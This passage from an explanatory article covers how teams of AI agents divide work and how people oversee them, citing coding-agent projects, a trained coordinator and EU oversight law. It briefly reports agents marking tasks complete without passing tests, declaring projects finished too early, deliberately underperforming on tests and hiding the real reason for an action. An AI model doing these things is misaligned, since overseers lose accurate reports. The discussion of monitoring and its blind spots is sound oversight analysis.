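They also estimated how errors spread, using the tokens in records of each run to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. Compared with a single agent, this measure was 17.2 times as high for independent agents, 7.8 times for the decentralized design, 5.1 times for the hybrid and 4.4 times with a central coordinator. It doesn't count wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, a single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, independent agents 63.0% and centrally coordinated teams 53.7%. The coordinator therefore seems to have prevented most of the damage from splitting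 up the work without making the team more reliable than one agent.

It is also unclear how much of this came from assigning tasks well, because Kim and colleagues' coordinator both divided the problem and checked the agents' results, and the experiment didn't separate the two. The rate of coordination failures, which include clashes over tasks, misread messages and agents with different information, is a closer measure of conflict. It was 1.8% with a central coordinator, 3.2% in the decentralized design and 12.4% in the hybrid. Kim and colleagues attribute the hybrid's higher rate to its complicated protocol.

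The decentralized teams' lead in web browsing is weak evidence that agents can divide work well by themselves. The agents in those teams debated a problem and settled on an answer together, whereas Mieczkowski and colleagues' agents had to claim separate pieces of work. The budgets were also small, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. Large software projects need many thousands of times as much, and a team is often used for them because one agent would take too long.

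### Task locks in large coding projects

In early 2026, two companies published accounts of such projects. Neither ran a controlled comparison, but both describe conflicts at a larger scale than in the experiments.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, set hundreds of agents to work on a web browser. Wilson Lin writes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents at first had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. Some agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it, and others changed the file without locking it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three, because most were waiting for it.

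A single lock can limit how fast a team works. Suppose a task takes an agent ten minutes, and it holds the lock for four of them. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the team can finish at most one task every four minutes, 2.5 times the rate of a single agent. Adding agents beyond the third only makes the queue for the lock longer.

Cursor then removed the lock. Agents could read the file at any time, but an edit failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the project went for long periods without progress. An allocation rule that prevents duplicate work can still leave important tasks undone if agents are free to choose the easy ones.

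Locks worked better at Anthropic. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. There was no coordinator. Each agent did the following, over and over:

1. It claimed a task by adding a small text file named after the task to a shared folder. If another agent had already claimed the task, git rejected the claim and the agent had to choose something else.
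2. It did the work in its own copy of the repository.
3. It merged the other agents' changes into its copy, sent the result to the shared repository and removed its claim.

In Carlini's method, each task had its own lock, so an agent was blocked only if it tried to claim a task that another agent held. In Cursor's first design, all agents shared one lock for every task. That may explain much of the difference in results, though the companies also used different models and instructions. Course slides from UT Austin reduce Carlini's method to two requirements, and any tools that meet them will do. Claims must be atomic (when two agents try to claim a task at once, exactly one succeeds), and each agent needs its own copy of the files.

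Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them. The locks stopped helping when the team tried to compile Linux. Until then, the agents could choose from hundreds of separate failing tests, but compiling Linux was one huge task, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini solved this by creating separate tasks. GCC, an established compiler, compiled a random selection of most of the Linux files, and the agents' compiler compiled the rest. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the files that the agents' compiler had compiled. Each agent got a different selection and so worked on different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, like the discount edits in the shop program, and further tests were needed to find them.

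The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build Linux for three types of processor, although it relies on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Carlini put most of the effort into the tests and other feedback the agents received, since a good lock can't make up for agents being unable to tell whether their work is correct.

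### Planners and workers

Cursor dealt with the neglected tasks by giving agents different roles. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* explains the final design and several earlier ones that failed.

In one early version of Cursor's system, a planner wrote the whole plan at the start, a lead agent handed out the tasks, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The team could move only as fast as its slowest worker, and the plan couldn't adapt to new problems. Cursor then had a single agent plan continuously, hand out tasks, review the code and merge the results. This agent had too much to do, and it sometimes stopped launching workers, did their work itself or declared the project finished too early.

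In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It breaks the project into tasks and can hand a large area to a subplanner, which can do the same. Workers pick up the tasks and complete them in their own copies of the repository, without talking to each other. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a report on what it did, what it learned and where it departed from the task.

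A planner has no information about which worker takes a task, or whether any worker has taken it yet. In the assignment table, by contrast, the tasks are given and the coordinator picks an agent for each. When the workers are copies of one model, they are about equally good at any task, so it matters little which one does it. The difficult decision is how to divide the project so that workers don't need to change the same code.

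Lin reports that the system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour. This rate measures activity more than useful work, and Cursor expected the browser's code to have flaws.

The planners didn't prevent every conflict, and Cursor stopped trying to prevent them all. It had added an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. When every commit had to be free of errors, a single small mistake could stop the whole system, and many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor now accepts a small, steady rate of errors and occasional clashes over a file, and Lin suggests a final round of repairs before a release. This is reasonable for an experimental browser but would be harder to defend for software that controls payments or medical equipment.

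These accounts don't show how much of the improvement came from the planners, because Cursor also changed its models and instructions along the way. Lin thinks the instructions mattered more than the models or the software that runs the agents.

### Training the coordinator

Cursor gave its planners their role through written instructions, whereas Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained a coordinator with reinforcement learning. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes the resulting system, Agent Swarm, in which the coordinator breaks up a problem, creates subagents to work on the parts and combines their answers. According to Kimi's announcement, the coordinator can direct up to 100 subagents, which together make up to 1,500 tool calls, such as web searches.

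Moonshot's coordinator is a learned dispatcher, and so an allocation layer, by the definitions used for robots. Moonshot froze the subagents during training, so they didn't learn to divide the work, and updated only the coordinator, which treated their answers as observations. This avoids the moving-target problem, because the subagents' behavior doesn't change while the coordinator learns. It also limits the credit-assignment problem, because one subagent's failed search no longer changes how all of them behave.

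The coordinator's reward is

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf measures the quality of the final answer. Early in training, the coordinator tends to do everything itself, much like Cursor's overloaded agent, so r_parallel rewards it for creating subagents. That alone would encourage it to create subagents with nothing useful to do. The term r_finish therefore rewards it for subtasks that subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that in the end only the answer counted.

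Moonshot also limited time by counting critical steps. For each stage of the work, it added the coordinator's own steps to those of the slowest subagent:

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ)

Suppose the coordinator takes one step to start three searches, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage counts as 31 critical steps, the coordinator's one plus the longest search's 30. If the coordinator splits the longest search into two of 15 steps, the count falls to 16. Counting steps this way encourages the coordinator to divide the work evenly, which resembles minimizing the makespan.

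But if the coordinator starts a second copy of the ten-step search, the number of critical steps stays at 31. The duplicate wastes computation, and it even counts as a success under r_finish if it completes. The coordinator has a reason to avoid duplicates only when they take the place of work that would have improved the answer or saved time.

On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for a single K2.5 agent. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%, and the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast. On Moonshot's own benchmark for work that can run in parallel, the swarm scored 58.3% and the single agent 41.6%.

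Much of the gain on BrowseComp may come from better use of memory and more computation rather than from dividing tasks. A long search uses up the amount of text a model can consider at once. A single agent that could discard old material and continue scored 74.9%, closing about 80% of the gap to the swarm. Subagents help with the same problem because each has its own memory and returns only relevant results. The swarm can also use more computation on each question. In the BrowseComp tests, the coordinator could take 15 steps and each subagent could take 100.

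These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of training, because the trained coordinator had subagents and the agent it was compared with worked alone. An untrained coordinator with the same subagents would be a better control. The most direct evidence that training helped is that accuracy and the number of subagents working in parallel both rose during training.

Running more subagents at once doesn't always save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as coordinators and measured how many subagents each ran at once and how much time this saved over doing the same work in sequence. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much time. The savings depended on whether the coordinator avoided needless waiting and repeated work.

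### Training the whole team

Language-model agents can also train together, which comes closer to learned coordination. Zhang (2026) surveys this work in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and finds that it largely adapts cooperative methods developed for other trained teams. Methods such as MAGRPO and MARFT train several agents as a team, while others, such as MATPO, train one model to play two roles.

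Many of these methods build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is common in training single language models. The model attempts the same problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above average. The simplest version for teams gives every agent the team's score. If two agents run the same search in a successful attempt, both get full credit, so training makes duplicate searches more likely.

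Teams of language-model agents also face the credit-assignment problem. The equivalent of COMA's remedy is to estimate how the result would have changed if one message had been different. Of the 84 works in Zhang's collection, only one, C3, explicitly does this. Far more assign credit to whole agents (23) or roles (10), which is easier but can't identify the message that caused a conflict. Running the agents already takes most of the training time, so testing many alternative messages would make training much slower.

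Zhang divides a coordinator's work into five decisions: when to create a subagent, which agent to give a task, how agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. As of May 2026, the collection contained no method that explicitly trains the decision to stop. This gap has practical consequences. Lin reports that Cursor's agents occasionally run for far too long.

Companies are deploying larger teams than most academic studies train. Moonshot's next model, K2.6, can direct up to 300 subagents over 4,000 steps, and a preview lets agents from different vendors work together. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer parallel coding agents, but Zhang notes that they haven't disclosed whether they train their models to coordinate. We therefore can't assume that a comparison such as *SwarmBench*'s between Kimi and Claude is between a model trained to coordinate and one that wasn't.

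None of the three main experiments directly compares a trained team with an external allocator. Mieczkowski and colleagues did not train their teams, nor did Kim and colleagues, and *Kimi K2.5* compares its trained coordinator with single agents. A fair test would run the same models on the same tasks, with the same token budget and task list, once with a live coordinator and once after training them to claim tasks themselves. It would also have to count duplicated work and overwritten files, because a strong model can often repair the damage from a conflict and still score well.

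## What people can see, stop and answer for

However a team of agents divides its work, people need to be able to find out which agent has which task and why, forbid an assignment, pause the team, change its priorities, and establish who is responsible if it causes harm. An allocation layer makes most of this easier because each assignment exists as data before any agent acts on it. In a trained team, the division of work may exist only in the agents' behavior.

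An allocation layer doesn't guarantee human control. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats human control and the allocation of work as separate matters. It notes that a critic may find a problem but have no authority to stop the work.

### Questions, vetoes and pauses

In the three-robot example, the best assignment sends R1 to B, R2 to A and R3 to C, at a total cost of 9. A supervisor may ask why R1 has B when its own cost for A is lower. The coordinator can answer by computing the best assignment in which R1 does anything else, which has a total cost of 12. Giving R1 any other task would therefore raise the team's total by at least 3.

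The coordinator handles a veto with the same calculation. If the supervisor forbids R1 to do B, the coordinator adds the constraint x₁ᴮ = 0 and solves the table again. Before confirming the veto, the supervisor sees that it makes the total 3 worse. If no robot may do B, the coordinator deletes B's column. R1 then does A, R3 does C, R2 stays idle, and B waits.

In a consensus auction, a supervisor can read the winners from any robot's list once the lists match, but a veto has to reach every robot that might bid. A trained team may have no such list. If R1's policy produces only its next move, an observer has to infer from R1's path that it is doing task B. Some trained agents do choose tasks explicitly, as in STAT, so engineers can record those choices. Engineers can also give each agent a fixed filter that removes forbidden tasks or moves, though the agents may perform badly if they never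 trained with it.

People can usually change priorities more easily with a coordinator, because they can raise the weight of an urgent task and the coordinator will reassign tasks in the next round. A team of agents trained to coordinate needs retraining unless urgency was one of its inputs during training.

Stopping the motors works in much the same way under external task allocation and learned coordination, since a stop signal doesn't depend on how the robots got their tasks. Pausing the external coordinator doesn't stop the robots immediately, because they will finish the tasks they already have. Finishing those tasks is useful when the coordinator crashes but dangerous when someone has stepped into an aisle.

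| What people need to do | Coordinator with a log | Trained team without an allocation layer |
|---|---|---|
| See who has which task | Read the current assignment | Watch the agents, or record their choices if they pick tasks explicitly |
| Find out why | Compare the best alternative assignment | Rerun the policy on recorded observations |
| Forbid an assignment | Remove an entry from the table | Add a filter to each agent, or retrain |
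| Pause the team | Withhold new tasks and send a stop signal | Send a stop signal to every agent |
| Change priorities | Change the weights | Retrain, unless urgency was already an input |

### One robot in a closed aisle

Suppose an electrician has to work from a lift in the aisle to B. The supervisor closes the aisle, but R1 drives in and hits the lift. With a coordinator, the log might contain these entries:

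| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Coordinator sends R1 to B, using map 41 |
| 10:00:20 | Supervisor closes the aisle, which creates map 42 |
| 10:00:21 | Coordinator withdraws B and orders R1 to stop |
| 10:00:26 | No confirmation from R1; coordinator repeats the order |
| 10:00:40 | R1 reports a collision |

Investigators can conclude that the first order was reasonable when the coordinator sent it and that the coordinator reacted to the closure within a second. They still need R1's records to find out whether it missed the stop order or received it and kept driving. But they can already question people's earlier decisions to let a robot keep moving without confirmed contact and to let the electrician in before every robot had confirmed the closure. If the log instead showed that the coordinator had sent R1 to B at 10:00:30 using map 41, the fault would be in how the coordinator updates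 its map. If the log had no entry for the closure, the supervisor might never have entered it.

The log identifies the program that gave the order but not necessarily the person responsible for it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes recording two links for each agent. Ownership ties the agent to a responsible person, and delegation gives it a specific, time-limited permission as a signed digital credential. The owner can revoke the permission early. For example, R1 might have had permission to enter the aisle until 10:15 before the supervisor revoked it at 10:00:20. A robot that is out of contact won't receive the revocation, so the permission needs to be short, like a coordinator's lease.

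Suppose a trained team without a log has the same accident. Nobody ordered R1 to go to B. R1's policy may have chosen B because R2 had just turned toward A. If R1 stored its observations, its memory and any random numbers it used, investigators can run the same network again, reproduce the choice, and then change one input at a time. If the policy enters the aisle with a probability of 0.90, and removing the closure marker from its observations raises this only to 0.91, the policy had practically ignored the marker. Investigators would then check whether any training run included closed aisles. If removing R2's turn lowers the probability to 0.20, R2's movement was a major cause, even though R2 was nowhere near the accident.

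If R1 stored nothing, investigators have little more than the robots' final positions and any camera footage. Much of the difference between the two cases therefore comes from the log, and engineers could give a trained team recorders too. Investigators would then know what each agent observed and did, but they would still have no record of an assignment, the alternatives to it, or a person's decision to approve it.

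### Explaining a trained team

In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) write that delegation remains opaque in teams that learn to coordinate, and that multi-agent systems lack ways to enforce accountability and monitoring. They think explanations can help people judge how far to trust an agent, but may not be reliable enough or work at a large scale.

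Rerunning a policy explains one decision. To describe how a team generally behaves, engineers can record many simulated missions and look for short rules that predict the choices, such as "R1 takes the nearest task unless R2 is closer". A rule's faithfulness is the share of choices it predicts correctly. Even a rule that predicts 95% of choices may well be wrong when an aisle is closed, because closures are unusual.

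Learned messages need a similar approach, because nobody defined what they mean. Suppose R1 sends R2 a number before each trip, and engineers record 500 trips to A and 500 to B. The number is above 0.5 before 480 of the trips to A and 30 of the trips to B. Reading a number above 0.5 as "I am going to A" and any other number as "I am going to B" is correct for 950 of the 1,000 messages, or 95%.

That accuracy shows that the message contains information about R1's task, but R2 may not use it. To find out, engineers can replace a high number with a low one, keep everything else the same, and check whether R2 chooses differently. They have to repeat the work after each training run because the newly trained agents may use high numbers for B. Hanabi agents from separate runs similarly gave the same hint different meanings.

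Agents built on language models usually write to each other in ordinary language, which is much easier to read. But an agent may give a sensible reason for its actions and leave out the one that mattered. Tomašev and colleagues point to experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on tests or recognized that they were being tested. They also warn that when people can't follow how agents carry out delegated tasks, it is hard to tell incompetence from malice.

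### Where the allocation layer falls short

An assignment log records what the coordinator ordered, which may differ from what an agent did. Mieczkowski and colleagues' coding agents, for example, could mark a task complete without passing its tests. Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule they call contract-first decomposition, under which a coordinator delegates a task only if someone can verify the result. If a task is too hard to check, the coordinator splits it until each part fits an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. For a parcel delivery, a scan at the destination may be enough.

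Splitting doesn't always help. Parts that pass separately can fail together, as the discount edits did in the shop program, so somebody still has to test the whole.

A log is also less informative if a neural network produced the costs. In the ride-hailing example, the log would list the weights of the airport and suburban trips, and perhaps the network's value for each destination. It wouldn't explain why the suburb was worth so little. Designers can limit the damage without understanding the network by adding rules to the matching step. For every rider i who has waited more than ten minutes, they can require

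Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1

so that the algorithm must send a driver however low the weight is. If more riders have passed the limit than there are drivers, no assignment satisfies the rule, and people have to decide in advance who waits.

Whoever runs the coordinator has power over every agent, which matters most when some of the agents are people. According to Tomašev and colleagues, a growing body of research links the software that assigns work in ride-hailing and logistics to worse jobs, stress and health risks. An operator that owns part of a shared robot fleet could also give its own robots the most profitable tasks.

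One answer is to divide the authority. One group could set the weights, another could stop the team, and a third could keep the log, so that nobody can give a harmful order and then erase the record of it. This slows changes, which is a reason to make an exception for stopping and let many people do it. Authority could also be divided among many market hubs where agents bid for tasks. Tomašev and colleagues prefer this to a central registry of agents, mainly because they think a registry is unlikely to scale. Each hub would still need an operator, although agents could leave one hub for another.

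People can approve every assignment only in small teams. Suppose 1,500 robots each get a new task every five minutes, or 300 assignments a minute. If each assignment takes a person ten seconds to check, the fleet needs 50 people who do nothing else. Tomašev and colleagues note that reviewers also miss more errors when they have to read long records of an agent's reasoning and keep switching between cases. How many agents one person can oversee depends on the task and on how costly a mistake would be.

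The supervisor's approval of R1's trip would also be no safeguard if the screen didn't show the closed aisle. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission discussion platform Futurium, argues that an organization should be able to show later what the reviewer saw when making the decision.

Reviewers can check a random sample instead. If a fault affects a share q of assignments, a sample of n includes at least one faulty assignment with probability

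1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A 1% sample of the fleet's assignments is three a minute, or 180 an hour, which one person can check. If 1% of assignments are faulty, an hour's sample has about an 84% chance of including at least one. If 0.1% are faulty, the chance is 16%. Sampling therefore works well for finding recurring faults, but it would almost certainly miss the single order that sends R1 into the aisle. Even if the sample included that order, a check after the fact wouldn't prevent the accident.

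Escalation is better suited to that case. A fixed rule could hold every order that involves a recently closed area until a person approves it, while ordinary orders go out immediately. But such a rule works only for dangers the designers thought of.

### What European law requires

Two EU laws set requirements for this kind of supervision, and as of December 2026 neither set applies yet. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text, the people in charge must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

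- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

These duties closely match seeing, forbidding and pausing. The article doesn't require an allocation layer, so a trained team could comply if people could monitor, override and stop it. It also doesn't set a minimum for how often a supervisor must notice a bad decision.

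Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. For most systems on the market before then, it will apply only if their design changes significantly. Annex III includes software that allocates tasks to workers based on their behavior or personal traits, so it may cover some dispatchers that assign rides to human drivers.

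Article 14 doesn't apply directly to warehouse robots, because the same amendment moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. EUROGIP (2026), a French organization that works on occupational risks, points out that the effect will depend on what the Commission puts in those requirements. The amendment also excludes AI that serves only efficiency or convenience from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The requirements therefore might not cover a program that only picks the nearest robot for a box, but they would probably cover one that keeps robots out of closed aisles.

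The European Union's machinery rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which will apply from January 20, 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. It doesn't cover ordinary motor vehicles, including driverless taxis. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machinery must have a supervisory function, through which a person watches it remotely, though not constantly. The supervisor must get a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement and an alert when a dangerous situation requires intervention. Through this function, the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position.

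This lets the supervisor pause the machine but not reassign tasks or change priorities. The machine must also be able to operate only when the supervisory function is active. Engineers try to keep robots working when a coordinator fails, but here the law deliberately requires a single point of failure because an unsupervised machine is more dangerous than a stopped one.

Several other requirements of the European Union's machinery regulation bear on R1's accident. A machine whose behavior can evolve must not act outside its defined task and movement space. The robot's own control system must perform the safety functions even when orders come from a remote supervisor, so R1 would need its own way to detect the lift unless the fleet worked in an enclosed zone. Manufacturers must also assess the risks of several machines working together as one system. Where relevant, a machine must be able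 to communicate to operators what it will do and why. This will be harder for a trained policy than for a coordinator with a table.

For machines with evolving behavior, software-based safety systems must also allow data on their decisions to be recorded and kept for a year, so that authorities can check whether the machine complies. This requirement doesn't cover task assignments, so a fleet could meet it by recording all of R1's braking decisions without recording why R1 was going to B.

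Teams of coding agents are largely outside both laws. They are not machinery, and the AI Act's oversight duties depend on whether the system has a high-risk use, not on how many agents it contains.

### Proposals for many interacting agents

Researchers have proposed broader rules for agents that belong to different owners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and adds seven headings, including network effects, commitment and trust, and security. It uses "conflict" for agents whose goals differ, so two robots with the same owner that drive to the same box are a case of miscoordination.

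The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A coordinator can fix miscoordination by giving the box to one robot. When bidders collude, the log can look normal, with every task assigned once, even though they are splitting a saving at the coordinator's expense. Real incidents don't always fit one category. The cars from three companies that blocked a street in Austin all needed to avoid a collision, but each was also trying to get through first.

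Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, another Google DeepMind paper, consider markets in which agents trade too fast for people to supervise each transaction. They propose oversight in three tiers:

1. Automated overseers monitor the market, enforce basic rules and flag anomalies.
2. Automated adjudicators examine the flagged cases and can freeze an account or transaction while they collect evidence.
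3. Human experts decide only the most complex, novel or serious cases.

All three tiers would rely on tamper-proof records and standard audit trails. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules.

This is escalation on a large scale, and it has the same weakness, since people never review a problem that the automated tiers fail to flag. Overseers built on the same model as the agents may well share their blind spots. Automatic freezes can also do harm, as the automatic failovers did in Amazon's outage. A tamper-proof record protects entries from later changes, but if an agent reports a task as done when it isn't, the record preserves the false report.

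Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues also recommend that the law treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much like a company. This would help where investigators can't trace the harm to one agent, as might happen with R1 and R2 in the trained team. But a temporary group of agents from five owners may lack a company's assets and directors, so the law would still have to determine which owners pay. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails make liability easier to handle but don't settle it.

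*Intelligent AI Delegation* discusses long chains in which one agent passes a task to another, which passes it on again. If each agent carries out any instruction that isn't clearly forbidden, a small misunderstanding at the start can become serious by the end. The paper therefore recommends that agents question ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them. It also proposes contracts that specify how each task will be monitored and verified, with penalties for breaches.

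Such contracts take time and computation. The paper acknowledges that short, routine, low-risk tasks may not justify this overhead, and suggests that agents skip the contracts for tasks below some level of complexity. Most warehouse trips would fall below that level, and so might R1's trip to B, which was routine until the aisle closed.

Neither Google DeepMind paper tests its system in practice. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends starting with supervised pilot programs, such as one using a city's fleet of autonomous delivery vehicles, to find out how the agents behave and whether the oversight works.
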